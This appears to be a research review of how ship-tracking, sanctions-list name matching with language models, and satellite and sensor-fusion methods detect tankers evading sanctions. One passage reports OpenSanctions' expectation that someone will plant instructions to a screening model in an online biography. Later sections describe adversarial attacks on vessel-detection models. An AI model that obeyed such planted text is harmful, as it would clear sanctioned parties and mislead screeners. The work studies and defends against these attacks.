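Two academic teams have tried to measure how common evasion is by running software over the AIS records of whole fleets. One looked for crude oil tankers that stop transmitting, and the other for ships that report physically impossible movements.

### What each practice looks like on a tracking screen

When a ship goes dark, its track stops in one place and resumes in another, hours or days later. Anyone with the data can see the gap, but not where the ship went in between.

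A self-spoofing ship keeps transmitting, so it leaves no gap. FleetLeaks' *Economists Develop Algorithm to Detect Russian Tankers Evading Sanctions in Arctic* (2026), a reposted University of Calgary article, gives the example of a tanker that loads at a Russian Arctic terminal while its signal places it hundreds of miles away in the Norwegian Sea. On a screen, the false track can pass for an ordinary voyage unless it shows something no ship could do.

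Regional GPS interference can produce the same strange track even when nobody on board has falsified the ship's position. A transmitter on land or in the air overpowers the satellite signals, so the ship's receiver calculates the wrong position and the AIS transponder broadcasts it. The main difference from deliberate falsification is that interference shifts the reported positions of many ships in the same area at once.

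In an open ship-to-ship transfer, two tankers broadcast adjacent positions for many hours. In a covert transfer, at least one tanker conceals its true position. If both switch off AIS, their tracks have gaps that overlap in time. If one falsifies its position instead, as the CCH Gas did off Malaysia, its track may have no gap.

### Sorting tankers without any known examples

*Charting the Uncharted* (Fernández-Villaverde, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 330 million AIS records from 2017 to 2023, covering about 2,160 crude oil tankers a year. It excludes tankers that carry refined products because their cargoes vary and are harder to estimate.

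Detectors are usually trained on examples already labelled as evasive or lawful, but no such set exists for tankers. Evaders conceal what they do, screening companies don't disclose how they label ships, and an evasive tanker may behave like any other while under scrutiny. The economists therefore used clustering, which groups items by similarity and needs no labelled examples.

Their software splits each tanker's record into trips and gives each one a suspicion score. A trip scores 1 if it starts or ends at a port in Iran, Syria, North Korea, Venezuela or Russia after oil sanctions on that country began. Any other trip goes through two tests, one for suspicious gaps and one for odd movement. It scores 1 if both tests flag it, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.

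The gap test checks whether a ship could have visited a sanctioned port, and whether it could have met another ship, during each of its longest periods without reporting its position.

For the port visit, the software works out how fast the ship would have needed to sail. Suppose a tanker disappears 150 km from an Iranian port and reappears 50 hours later, 200 km from the same port. It would have needed to average only 7 km/h to make the visit. If 20% of recorded tanker speeds are 7 km/h or slower, the gap scores 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. If the gap had lasted only ten hours, the ship would have needed to average 35 km/h, which few tankers reach, and the score would be close to zero.

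To score a possible meeting at sea, the software takes pairs of ships that were silent at the same time and extends each ship's last known heading in a straight line. If the lines cross, it calculates the speed each ship would have needed to reach the crossing point by the middle of the shared silence and then travel to where it reappeared. Again, a lower required speed gives a higher score. The AIS handshake described in C4ADS's study of the Protean Fleet would probably defeat this measure, because a stand-in broadcasts one ship's identity during most of the transfer.

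The movement test uses average speed, variation in speed and a detour factor, which is the distance sailed divided by the direct distance between the trip's start and end. The test is the method's only defence against self-spoofing. It helped identify the Blazers, a tanker whose signal showed it drifting off Angola for a long period in September 2023.

The final step turns each tanker into a point with five coordinates for each year: its average trip score, the share of its trips spent idle, its age, the number of ships its operator has, and the risk ranking of its flag. An algorithm called K-means then divides the points into two groups:

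1. It picks two random starting points as the centres of the groups.
2. It assigns each tanker to the nearer centre.
3. It moves each centre to the average position of the tankers assigned to it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.

The economists call the more suspicious group "dark" and the other "white". The dark group averaged 555 tankers a year, about a quarter of the crude fleet. Membership was fairly stable, with 20.6% of tankers dark in every year with data, 65.7% in none, and 13.7% in only some.

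### What the 555 tankers have in common

K-means always returns as many groups as the user asks for. It would have split the fleet in two even if no tanker had ever evaded sanctions, so the existence of a dark group isn't evidence of evasion.

The dark share was highest in 2017, at 29.7%, before the United States reimposed sanctions on Iranian oil exports and before the measures against Venezuelan and Russian oil. By 2023 it had fallen to 23.7%. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the arrival of new white tankers. The decline may also mean that the dark group partly consists of old tankers with small operators and risky flags, whether or not they carry sanctioned oil.

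The software also defines a long gap separately for each ship, as a silence longer than 99% of the intervals between that ship's own signals. Even a tanker that transmits almost perfectly will therefore have some "long" gaps. This may help explain why white and dark ships had similar shares of trips with such gaps. The economists recognise that gaps alone don't separate the groups, so they look at where each gap occurred.

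Lawful trade can also raise a ship's score. The tanker Sino Star called at St Petersburg in early 2023 and, according to the paper, complied with the price cap, but the scoring rule gives any such trip a 1. Only the ship's other characteristics could then keep it out of the dark group.

The estimate also leaves out crude tankers that broadcast no AIS signals at all, because the software can't construct trips for them. The economists cite Lloyd's List Intelligence figures that put the number of these tankers at about 700 each year. Some are out of service or laid up, and some are probably working in secret. If 100 of the 700 were carrying sanctioned oil, the dark fleet would be almost a fifth larger than the estimate.

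To check their results, the economists compiled a list of 25 tankers that trade publications, data companies and journalists had already exposed. The tankers had 42 ship-years of suspected evasion between them, and the method flagged 35 (83%). A simpler version that used only age, operator and flag found 23, so the tracking data helped. In two of the seven missed ship-years, the ship had no AIS data.

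This result is encouraging, but the test set contains only ships that had already been caught through carelessness or bad luck. It also contains no lawful ships, so it doesn't give a false-positive rate, and a method that labelled every tanker dark would have scored 42 out of 42.

### Half the world's seaborne crude, or 7%?

The paper claims that dark ships carried 9.3 million tonnes of crude a month, "nearly half of global seaborne crude oil exports". But the same sentence also gives the amount as 7% of all crude exports recorded in UN Comtrade, the United Nations trade database.

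These two percentages can't both describe world trade. According to the paper's introduction, more than three-quarters of the crude trade goes by sea. If 9.3 million tonnes is 7% of the whole trade, it can be at most about 9% of the seaborne part.

The denominator, the "seaborne" total, appears to cover only exports that were recorded as seaborne, so it leaves out a great deal of oil that went by ship. UN Comtrade has a field for the mode of transport, but according to the OECD, only around a third of countries filled it in for even one detailed trade flow in 2022, and the database has no such figures for the European Union, Japan or the United States. UN Comtrade also warns users that some countries have no breakdown by transport mode.

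Ship-tracking data give a much larger total. PortNews' *EU's seaborne imports of crude oil from Russia declined by -12.2% y-o-y* (2023) reports the shipbroker Banchero Costa's figures for world crude loadings, excluding domestic voyages. The table compares the possible denominators. The first two are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Denominator | Million tonnes a month | 9.3 million as a share |
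|---|---|---|
| Exports that UN Comtrade records as seaborne | About 19 | About half |
| All crude exports in UN Comtrade | About 133 | 7% |
| Tracked crude loadings, 2019 | 176 | 5.3% |
| Tracked crude loadings, 2021 | 157 | 5.9% |
| Tracked crude loadings, 2022 | 171 | 5.4% |

Saudi Arabia alone loaded about 30 million tonnes a month in 2022, more than the supposed world total. UNCTAD's *International maritime trade* (2024) puts all goods shipped by sea in 2023 at 12,292 million tonnes. Crude would be less than 2% of that under the supposed total, but it is about a sixth on the tracking figures. The 7% reading is therefore the one that fits known trade, though the more precise figure is 5% to 6% of seaborne crude.

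The estimate of 9.3 million tonnes a month is more believable. It comes to about 2.2 million barrels a day, and OFAC put Iran's exports alone at 1.6 million in early 2025. But it covers more than the oil that tankers moved while not broadcasting, because the economists also counted trips from sanctioned countries on which a dark-group tanker had no long gap. They may also have overestimated the flow by assuming that every tanker was full, and underestimated it by leaving out refined products and tankers that never broadcast. An earlier version of the paper by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues put the flow at 7.8 million tonnes a month and 43% of seaborne exports.

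The incomplete records may also affect the paper's economic conclusions. The paper reports that recorded seaborne exports fell by nearly 50% in January 2023, just after the price cap began, and that dark shipping made up for much of the loss. But its own data from Kpler show OPEC's exports to Europe and China holding fairly steady, so a change in which countries reported seems a likelier explanation for much of the drop than a real fall in exports.

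Other researchers have repeated the claim. Jung (2025), in *Watching Trade from Space*, writes that dark vessels carry around two-fifths of "recorded seaborne crude". The word "recorded" is accurate, but it excludes more crude than most readers would guess.

### Ships that report impossible movements

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, looked for false signals instead of missing ones. Their main aim was to map regional GPS interference, which endangers ships whether or not anyone is evading sanctions. They analysed AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025, most of it from the satellite company Spire.

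The software first examines each ship separately. A Kalman filter, a standard tool in navigation, predicts where the ship should be next by assuming that it holds its speed and heading:

predicted position = last estimated position + velocity × time elapsed

When the next report arrives, the filter compares it with the prediction and updates its estimate. The software flags a report as implausible if it is more than 5 km from the prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots, or puts the ship on land. Large commercial ships normally sail well below 30 knots, and ordinary GPS errors are at most a few hundred metres. To avoid reacting to a single bad reading, the software records an episode only when at least 70% of the reports in a half-hour are implausible.

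This produced 17,936 episodes from 2,663 ships, or fewer than 1% of the vessels studied. Half of the episodes lasted 40 minutes or less.

The software then compares ships by drawing a line, for each episode, from the last believable position before the anomaly to the first one after it. If several ships' lines cross in the same area and their anomalies overlap in time, an outside transmitter is the likely cause. A second clustering method, DBSCAN, finds places with at least five crossings within a 50 km radius. The software puts ships whose anomalies match no other ship's in a separate category for self-spoofing or faulty equipment.

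Raymaker and colleagues found 31 zones where many ships showed the same kind of anomaly. They judged the evidence of GPS spoofing to be strong in 22 zones and weaker in nine. They graded the zones themselves and knew which ones they were grading. Outside reports supported 13 of the 22 strong cases, including four zones in the Black Sea and one near Port Sudan in the Red Sea. The other nine strong cases were new, and the evidence for them came only from the ships' tracks. In the Gulf of Mexico, for example, almost 200 ships appeared to jump north, south, east or west at the same time on 31 December.

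Ships in a typical zone flew 30 different flags, which makes coordinated deception by their crews very unlikely. The researchers also ran the software on 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of ships at the median port and 0.8% at the worst, Hamburg, where several ships were using the same MMSI. These checks suggest few false positives in ordinary traffic.

All 31 zones also remained when the researchers moved the 5 km threshold anywhere between 2 and 10 km. The number of affected ships is much less certain. At its peak, the Gulf of Mexico zone affected 13 ships under a strict definition and 1,196 under a loose one.

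### The Hyperion and the other self-spoofers

The Hyperion, a tanker carrying Russian crude to China, illustrates how the method distinguishes ships that falsify their own positions from ships affected by interference. Its reported positions formed circles on land near Vladivostok at times that matched its real voyages. Other ships on the same route showed nothing comparable, so Raymaker and colleagues concluded that the false positions came from the Hyperion itself. The US, the EU, the UK and others sanctioned the tanker between January and July 2025.

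When a ship's reported positions form a circle on land, they hide where the ship is, but anyone who looks at a map can see that something is wrong. The Reef's false tracks, which pointed to ports in Iraq and Bangladesh, were far more useful to its operator.

The researchers compared their results with the US, EU and UK sanctions lists and estimated that between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels were probably self-spoofing. The range is wide mainly because the two figures use different standards of proof. The lower figure counts only ships that had a half-hour in which at least 70% of their reports were implausible, while the upper figure includes any ship with at least one implausible report, which a glitch could produce.

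Shared identities widen the range further. If another ship borrows a sanctioned tanker's MMSI, the jumps in the combined track make the tanker look like a self-spoofer. The researchers looked for changes of name, call sign or flag under the same MMSI, but they acknowledge that the ambiguity between self-spoofing and impersonation remains.

The true number could also lie outside the range. A tanker that falsifies its position inside an interference zone may be mistaken for a ship affected by the interference, which matters because Russian oil is shipped through the Black Sea and the Baltic. The filter also flags only physically implausible movements, so a false track that resembles an ordinary ship's would not be counted even among the 215.

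Raymaker and colleagues argue that crews falsify their position instead of switching off their signal because a missing signal now attracts more suspicion. Insurers, ports and the classification societies that certify ships watch for gaps, and a tanker in sanctioned trade still needs insurance and somewhere to dock. A false position keeps the signal continuous. It won't fool people at the port, who can see the ship, but it can mislead regulators and cargo analysts who follow the voyage from a distance. The crew therefore needs to falsify the position only while the ship is near the place where it loads or unloads.

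This explanation relies on earlier writing about sanctions evasion, since the researchers had no evidence from the operators. It does fit the 2020 US advisory's emphasis on AIS gaps.

### Why counts of the shadow fleet disagree

Both studies counted ships that hide or falsify their position, not the shadow fleet as most people use the term. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues distinguish the shadow fleet from their dark ships because a shadow tanker may carry Russian oil without Western insurance or ownership while broadcasting its true position throughout. Their count includes an old tanker that goes dark near Iran even if it has never carried Russian oil.

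*Flags of Deceit* (Brunila, 2026), a study of how sanctioned ships change flags, gives several figures for the size of the Russian shadow fleet. The highest, 1,942 ships, comes from Windward, which sells screening. Brunila's own data came from OpenSanctions, which labelled 807 ships as shadow fleet in February 2026, while the anonymously run site FleetLeaks listed 882 sanctioned ships. An opinion article in The Maritime Executive, *Sanctions Drive Growth of a Parallel Shipping Economy* (2026), puts the worldwide shadow fleet at 1,000 to 1,500 tankers.

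| Count | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 555 | Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues | Crude tankers in the more suspicious of two groups; yearly average for 2017–2023 |
| 600 to 1,400 | Centre for International Law | The shadow fleet, with disagreement over which ships to include |
| 673 | EU sanctions list | Ships listed after the 21st package of Russian sanctions |
| 807 | OpenSanctions, in Brunila | Ships under its shadow-fleet label, February 2026 |
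| 882 | FleetLeaks, in Brunila | Sanctioned ships in the Russian shadow fleet, February 2026 |
| 1,000 to 1,500 | The Maritime Executive | Tankers worldwide, including those serving Iran and Venezuela |
| Up to 1,942 | Windward, in Brunila | A vendor's estimate of the Russian shadow fleet, sanctioned or not |

The three counts from sanctions data measure what governments have done, so they can grow with every new round of sanctions even if no ship joins the fleet. They also leave out any ship that no government has found.

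The broader counts depend on how much suspicion is enough to include a ship in the shadow fleet. Windward classes ships as "gray" if they have irregularities such as opaque ownership or frequent flag changes, and as "dark" if they manipulate AIS or use other deceptive practices. Shipfinex, a commercial site, reports that Windward had found more than 1,000 gray ships by late 2024. Including them could more than double a narrow count.

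The estimated share of oil carried also depends on how many ships are counted. Brunila cites an estimate that a fleet of 1,942 ships would carry up to 17% of seaborne crude, which is still far below half. The 17% is about three times the share calculated from the 9.3 million tonnes, but the two figures cover different ships and years.

### Why nobody knows the miss rate

Neither team could say how many evaders its software missed. Reviewers of Raymaker and colleagues' paper were concerned that it reported no false-positive or missed-detection rates. The researchers replied that there is no independent record at that scale of which positions were real.

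Counting ships that don't transmit AIS doesn't show how many are deliberately hiding, because some vessels don't have to carry it. *Maritime Activities Observed Through Open-Access Positioning Data* (2025), using an earlier comparison of satellite images with AIS, reports that about 21% of vessels in and around the Baltic had no matching signal. Fishing boats were especially likely to be unmatched.

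Port-level data have a similar problem. Jung compared satellite radar with an AIS-based record of trade at Russian ports and found that the two diverged after February 2022. At Baltic and Black Sea ports, radar activity roughly doubled relative to AIS activity. Evasion could explain much of this, and Jung points out that dark shipping is concentrated in the same places. But GPS interference is concentrated there too, and it could make ships that are not hiding disappear from a port's records. The statistical evidence is also borderline, and Jung does not convert the difference into tonnes of oil.

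The Calgary economists Lucija Muehlenbachs and Ajornie Taylor plan to test their detector by checking whether sanctioned tankers behave differently from other tankers. This could show that sanctioned ships spoof more often as a group, but not how many spoofers the detector misses, because being on a sanctions list doesn't prove that a ship spoofs, and some unlisted ships may also be evaders.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues found satellite images of the tanker Roma loading at Iran's Kharg Island with its AIS off, and of several other dark-group ships in port or alongside another tanker. They looked for these images after the software had flagged the ships, so the images support some of its positive results but don't show how many ships it missed. To find that out, they would need images of a random sample of white tankers during their AIS gaps, and they say cost limited how many images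 they could check.

Such a sample would still leave out the roughly 700 tankers that never broadcast, because they have no gaps to sample. To find ships that send a believable false track, researchers would have to check positions that look normal. Nobody has published an estimate of how many tankers evade sanctions in either of these ways.

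## Controlled tests of name matching and ship detection

In a controlled test, researchers know the right answer for every case, so they can count what a detector misses. Fleet-wide studies can't do this because nobody has a record of which ships were evading. But researchers usually create the evasive cases in a controlled test by altering ordinary data, so a detector that passes may still miss evasion methods the researchers didn't think of.

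Most of the tests below involved no attempt at evasion. Two included an attacker, but neither attacker was moving sanctioned cargo.

### Counting the edits between two names

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one name into another. *Change, Divergence & Evasion*, an analysis by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells sanctions screening, mentions a ship that changed its name from Arsenyev to Asenyev. Only the R was deleted, so the edit distance is 1.

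One edit matters more in a short name than in a long one, so software usually converts the distance into a score out of 100:

similarity = 100 × (1 − number of edits ÷ length of the longer name)

Arsenyev has eight letters, so this pair scores 100 × (1 − 1/8) = 87.5. A bank would catch the renamed ship if it flagged scores of 85 or more, but not if it flagged only scores of 90 or more.

The table applies the formula to other pairs. The ship names come from LexisNexis. Akkord and Lauryn are two names for the same tanker. The versions of NPC International come from *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a study by researchers at the US Federal Reserve Board.

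| Name on the list | Name to check | Edits | Score | Same ship or company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenyev | Asenyev | 1 | 88 | Yes |
| Triumph | Trium | 2 | 71 | Yes |
| Diamond | Almond | 3 | 57 | Yes |
| NPC International | NVC International | 1 | 94 | No |
| NPC International | N.P.C. Int'l | 12 | 29 | Yes |
| Akkord | Lauryn | 6 | 0 | Yes |

The formula compares only characters, so a different company scores 94 and an abbreviation of the right one scores 29. Software can fix some of these errors by expanding abbreviations before it compares names, but no spelling rule connects Akkord with Lauryn.

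### The Federal Reserve test

Allen and Hatfield tested whether large language models match names and addresses better than fuzzy matching, which looks for approximate matches using methods such as edit distance. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's sanctions lists, covering ten countries. They compared each entry with an exact copy, an unrelated entry, a variant that referred to the same party or place, and a similar entry that referred to a different one. This gave 2,756 comparisons for each model.

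The researchers used a larger and a smaller model from each of four families: Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova. Each model read a few worked examples and then scored every pair from 0 to 100. The best fuzzy method used different formulas depending on the length of the text. To make the comparison fair to this method, the researchers first removed punctuation and expanded common abbreviations such as "ltd".

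On average, across thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method, and the smaller models produced 80% fewer. Both groups found 11% more of the true matches. The language models' scores clustered near 0 and 100, so the threshold made little difference to their results. The fuzzy methods lost many true matches as the threshold rose.

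The language models found 40% more matches than the average fuzzy method on uncleaned text. Cleaning the text with a short list of spelling rules achieved more than half of this gain, cutting the models' advantage to about 17%. Cleaning hardly changed their reduction in false positives. A bank that switched to language models could therefore expect to save a lot of reviewers' time but catch only somewhat more sanctioned parties.

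The language models were also slow. The larger ones took an average of 180 seconds to make 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took about seven milliseconds, so the difference was more than four orders of magnitude. To reduce the delay, Allen and Hatfield built a cascade, which uses a language model only for the hard cases:

1. If the two texts are identical, score them 100.
2. Otherwise, calculate the fuzzy score.
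3. If it is below 45, treat the pair as different. If it is above 98, treat it as a match.
4. Send everything in between to the language model.

The cascade cut the larger models' running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy, and using only the fastest models halved it again. The researchers chose the limits of 45 and 98 from results on the same kind of data, so a bank with different customers might need different limits.

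GPT-4o, a language model that wasn't in the main test, generated the variants when the researchers asked for "subtle and plausible" changes. None were chosen by evaders. The researchers checked the output in small batches. Even so, language models may be unusually good at recognising the kinds of changes that another language model generates.

The test also left out much of what makes sanctions lists hard to screen against. It included no names of ships or people, and the main languages of all ten countries use the Roman alphabet. Allen and Hatfield point out that the most common original languages on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, and that names in these languages can be spelled in many ways in English. Half of the test pairs were true matches, which are rare in a bank's daily work.

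### A valid name that belongs to another ship

Matching ships by name can fail even when the names are spelled correctly, because sanctions lists can give the same ship different names. LexisNexis Risk Solutions reports that the tanker with IMO number 9259599 is the Akkord on the EU's sanctions list, the Hai II on the US list and the Lauryn on the UK list. Another tanker, number 9274446, is listed as the Admiral, the HS Star and the Sorion.

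In April 2026, according to the same analysis, 170 ships were on all three lists under Russia-related sanctions. Only 92 of them had the same name on every list, and 60 of the 170 were sailing under a name that was on none of the lists. A bank with all three lists and a perfect name matcher would still miss those 60 ships if it searched only by name.

The analysis understates how much the lists overlap. It gives the 170 shared ships as 10.2% of 1,674, but that total adds the three lists together, so it counts many ships two or three times. Its other figures imply 937 different ships, which makes the shared portion 18%.

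A search by IMO number would find all 170, as long as each ship gives its real number. A ship can broadcast another ship's number, as the Subblic did when it used the clean identity of the Hai Zhou 168, although LexisNexis describes the number as the one identifier that operators cannot change.

If a bank had checked the name Hai Zhou 168 with the best language model in the Federal Reserve test, the software would have found nothing similar on the sanctions lists and cleared the ship. The name comparison would have been correct, but the bank would have been wrong to believe that the ship was the Hai Zhou 168. A more accurate name matcher can't correct that mistake.

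Language models can use information other than names to match records. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* describes an experiment in which one model decides whether two records refer to the same party and another looks for reasons to reject the decision. Two Austrian council deputies had a similarity score of 0.97, but the system kept them apart because one served in the village of Schlins and the other in the village of Schruns. OpenSanctions, which sells screening data, gives examples rather than error rates.

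A similar system could in principle read an investigator's report and connect a ship with its former identity, but it would also read text that evaders can influence. OpenSanctions expects that someone will eventually plant instructions to the model in an online biography, such as a statement that a minister has never laundered money.

### How satellites find a silent ship

The three kinds of satellite that screeners use to check AIS have different weaknesses. Radar satellites send out radio pulses and make images from the echoes, in which ships usually appear as bright spots on darker water. But the images are grainy, and docks, rocks and waves near the coast can look like ships. Optical satellites take photographs that are easier to interpret, but they need daylight and a clear sky.

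Other satellites pick up signals from a ship's communication and navigation equipment and calculate where they came from. Grimm, Jongman and colleagues (2026), in *Pairing AIS with RF*, report that one commercial system is accurate to about a kilometre in good conditions, with roughly three hours between passes. The signals don't carry the ship's name, and one ship can produce several detections because it has several devices on board.

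To compare these detections with AIS, the software estimates where each broadcasting ship was when the satellite passed, using the positions the ship reported before and after. It then pairs each detection with a nearby estimate and looks for detections that have no match.

In *Dark VesselNet*, Sharma (2026) describes software that combines radar, photographs and AIS. Sharma warns that estimating a suspicious ship's position between two reports may be misleading, because the ship may not have sailed straight between the reported positions. Sharma tests the software's individual components but gives no detection rates.

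### Estimating a ship's size from radar

A ship that isn't transmitting AIS signals breaks the rules only if it has to carry AIS. The requirement covers all passenger ships, other ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, and other ships of 500 or more on other voyages. Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume, which a radar image doesn't show directly.

*SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates ships' gross tonnage from radar images. A neural network finds each ship in the image and estimates its length, width and type. The system then looks up ships of similar size and type in a table and uses their tonnage as a guide. No public dataset had everything the researchers needed, so they trained the parts of the system on separate datasets.

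The researchers tested the system on public data and on a small set of their own images, which were less sharp. F1 is a single score that combines precision and recall.

| Measure | Public data | Their own images |
|---|---|---|
| Image resolution | 0.5 to 3 metres per pixel | 10 metres per pixel |
| Detection (F1) | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| Average error in length | 7.6% | 18.1% |
| Average error in width | 11.7% | 18.5% |
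| Average error in tonnage, using true dimensions | 21.0%, on a separate table of ships | 14.4% |
| Average error in tonnage, using dimensions from radar | No tonnage labels | 58.5% |

The tonnage error rose from 14% to 58% when the system had to work from the radar image alone, because errors in length and width added up. This is a serious problem for a fishing boat close to the tonnage limit of 300, but a large oil tanker is so far above the limit that a 58% error wouldn't change the result.

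The ships in the researchers' own images were all broadcasting, because the researchers used AIS data to label them. This is less of a weakness than the lack of real evaders in the name-matching test. Switching off a transponder doesn't change the hull, so radar should detect a silent ship about as well as a broadcasting one. A larger gap for sanctions work is that the ship-type classifier was trained only on general cargo ships, bulk carriers and fishing vessels, and had no category for tankers.

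### Predicting where a silent ship went

High-resolution images cover only a small part of the sea, so searchers need to know roughly where to look. *Sea-cret Agents* (Bavikadi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents software to predict where a ship goes after its signal stops. The study used AIS data from 614 vessels in the Black Sea between January 2022 and March 2023.

The software divides the sea into cells of about 5.5 square kilometres. It learns rules from past voyages about what ships normally do next, for example that a ship often turns sharply after slowing down. It then ranks the cells that a missing ship is most likely to enter.

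In the main test, the researchers hid the second half of each voyage and measured how many cells on the hidden route the software found. It found 99% of them with a search area of 30 square kilometres. A deep-learning model found at most 57%, and needed a search area of about 82 square kilometres to do so.

The researchers had hidden parts of tracks that the ships had broadcast. None of the ships had gone dark to avoid detection, so the software mostly had to predict ordinary voyages. A tanker on its way to a secret transfer may behave differently. When the researchers started the hidden part at a real gap in the signal, or where a ship had stayed in one place for unusually long, the median F1 score fell by no more than 0.07. That is reassuring, but a gap in the signal isn't necessarily deliberate.

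An industry partner also supplied data on four voyages on which outside evidence had confirmed AIS tampering. The software needed between 13 and 54 square kilometres, or 4% to 17% of the search space, to cover the hidden activity. Those figures imply a search space of only about 300 square kilometres, which a tanker sailing at 20 km/h could cross in about an hour. Four cases are also too few to estimate how often the method would fail.

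The rules describe normal behaviour, so an operator who knew them could choose a less normal route. Bavikadi and colleagues leave adversaries who try to avoid detection to future work.

### Matching a radio signal to a ship

Companies that locate ships by radio don't publish their data, so Grimm and colleagues simulated it from AIS tracks of cargo ships along the US coast in January 2024. They picked a position from each track every three to four hours and moved it a random distance, averaging about a kilometre, to imitate a satellite's error. This gave them 17,081 artificial radio detections.

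The task was to work out which track each detection came from. For 10,903 detections, only one ship had been close enough, so the answer was obvious. Grimm and colleagues measured accuracy on 4,942 of the others, each with two to nine possible tracks. A simple rule that picked the closest track in distance and time was right 90% of the time. Their more elaborate statistical model was right 86% of the time at best, and choosing at random would have been right 41% of the time.

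They then imitated silent ships by deleting the tracks of a randomly chosen fifth of the vessels, which left those ships' radio detections with no correct match. About 70% of these detections were easy to recognise because no other ship's track was nearby. In the other 984 cases, the software could mistake the silent ship for a neighbour. Given one detection from a silent ship and one from a broadcasting ship, the simple rule still rated the broadcasting ship as the better match about 90% of the time.

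Smugglers don't go dark at random. Most of the Protean Fleet's transfers took place in crowded waters, where the many nearby ships would make a silent tanker harder to match. The fleet's AIS handshakes, in which a stand-in ship makes a false broadcast, would add to the difficulty, because a radio detection of the hidden tanker might match that broadcast and appear to confirm it.

The data also left out some of the behaviour that screeners most want to find. Grimm and colleagues removed ships with an average speed below 5 km/h and split tracks wherever a signal was missing for more than about nine minutes. These were reasonable ways to get reliable answers, but they excluded most ships that went silent mid-voyage and many that were waiting, as tankers do during a transfer.

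### Detecting a ship without identifying it

A satellite can show that a ship is present without identifying it. The tanker Kingsway, for example, at first used the identity of a ship about five metres shorter. The average length error in the radar study was 7.6% on the sharper images, or about eight metres for a 107-metre ship like the Kingsway, so radar could easily have missed the difference.

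Even a perfect measurement of length wouldn't have helped once the Kingsway had an identity that closely matched its own length. A ship like this could broadcast its true position under a false name. Radar, photographs and radio signals would all show a ship at the position reported on AIS, so comparing them with AIS would reveal no discrepancy.

Satellite checks therefore work much better against ships that go dark or falsify their position than against ships with a laundered identity. An operator who fears satellite detection has a reason to prefer identity laundering, although it is slower and harder to arrange.

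### Artificial anomalies

Some anomalies, such as a broken transponder, happen naturally. Researchers create others by altering normal data. An adaptive adversary, who learns how a detector works and changes behaviour to avoid being flagged, produces anomalies that the detector is likely to miss. A detector that performs well on natural or artificial anomalies may therefore not perform as well on adaptive ones.

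Results on artificial anomalies aren't always good either. In *AIS-LLM*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2025) combined AIS data with a language model to predict ships' movements, estimate collision risk and detect unusual behaviour. They used a method from earlier research to generate anomalies in traffic near the Greek port of Piraeus. Their system had the best results of the five they compared, with a precision of 66% and a recall of 44%, which means it missed more than half of the anomalies, though none was designed to evade it.

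Real evasion can be easier to spot than a researcher's version of it. The Hyperion's circles on land, for example, would fail a simple check against a map. The test had no sanctions cases, so it can't show whether recall on real evaders would be higher or lower than 44%.

### Phantom ships on three sensors

*Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) tested a detector against deliberate attacks. The tests, off Plymouth, England, involved an uncrewed research boat that used AIS, radar and a camera to recognise other vessels. The attacks were meant to make it detect ships that weren't there.

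Their defence used sensor fusion, which combines information from different sensors. Each sensor had its own model to detect ships in its data. The system then checked whether other sensors had detected the same object and whether the positions and sizes matched. For example, if AIS reported an oil tanker but the radar echo was the size of a buoy, the system reduced its confidence that the tanker was real.

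The table gives the average confidence, from 0 to 1, in ships that didn't exist. Lower is better.

| Attack | Separate models | Combined system |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes across the whole image | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| A misleading patch in the camera image | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Three false contacts | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Five false contacts | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The system completely rejected a single false contact, probably because no other sensor confirmed it. Walter and colleagues report an error reduction of up to 100%, but this applies only to the one-contact test. With three false contacts, the combined system was still 69% confident in them on average, possibly because false AIS and radar contacts sometimes confirmed each other.

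Compressing the image worked better than sensor fusion when the attacker had made small changes across it. Compression removes fine detail, and it reduced the average confidence to 0.33 in this case. But it can also erase distant ships, and it does nothing about false AIS signals.

The closest parallel in sanctions screening is self-spoofing, in which a tanker broadcasts a false position and creates a phantom ship there. The one-contact result suggests that an independent sensor would expose the phantom, provided it covered the false position. This boat always had its radar on board, whereas a bank or insurer would have to buy satellite data for the right place and time.

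Walter and colleagues designed the altered images to fool the separate models, and the camera patch to fool only the camera model. Attacks designed to fool the combined system might have worked better. The attacks they tested also added ships to the picture, while a smuggler usually wants a real ship to go unnoticed or pass for another.

### Disguised boats near ports

*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) studies small uncrewed boats that might attack a port while posing as fishing or leisure craft. The study concerns physical security, not sanctions, but it separates hiding a vessel from giving it a false identity, and both problems also arise in screening.

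The first tests used adversarial patches, which are printed patterns designed to confuse image-recognition software. Reifschneider digitally added them to pictures of boats. The patches made the software fail to detect the boat in up to 29% of attempts when the attacker knew the model or a closely related one. Against a different type of model, they worked only 5% to 8% of the time. In 420 attempts, no patch made the software label a hostile boat as harmless.

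Hiding a boat from the camera doesn't help much if radar can still detect it, because a simple rule can raise an alarm whenever radar shows a vessel that the camera doesn't. A convincing physical disguise avoids the alarm because both sensors detect a boat and the camera labels it as harmless. Similarly, a tanker that goes dark creates a mismatch between AIS and a satellite image, but a tanker with a laundered identity may not.

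Reifschneider assumed that a disguise would fool the camera, and tested whether the boat's movements would still give it away. The software learned from a week of US AIS data how different types of vessels normally move. Reifschneider then replaced the final part of ordinary boats' recorded voyages with a simulated attack.

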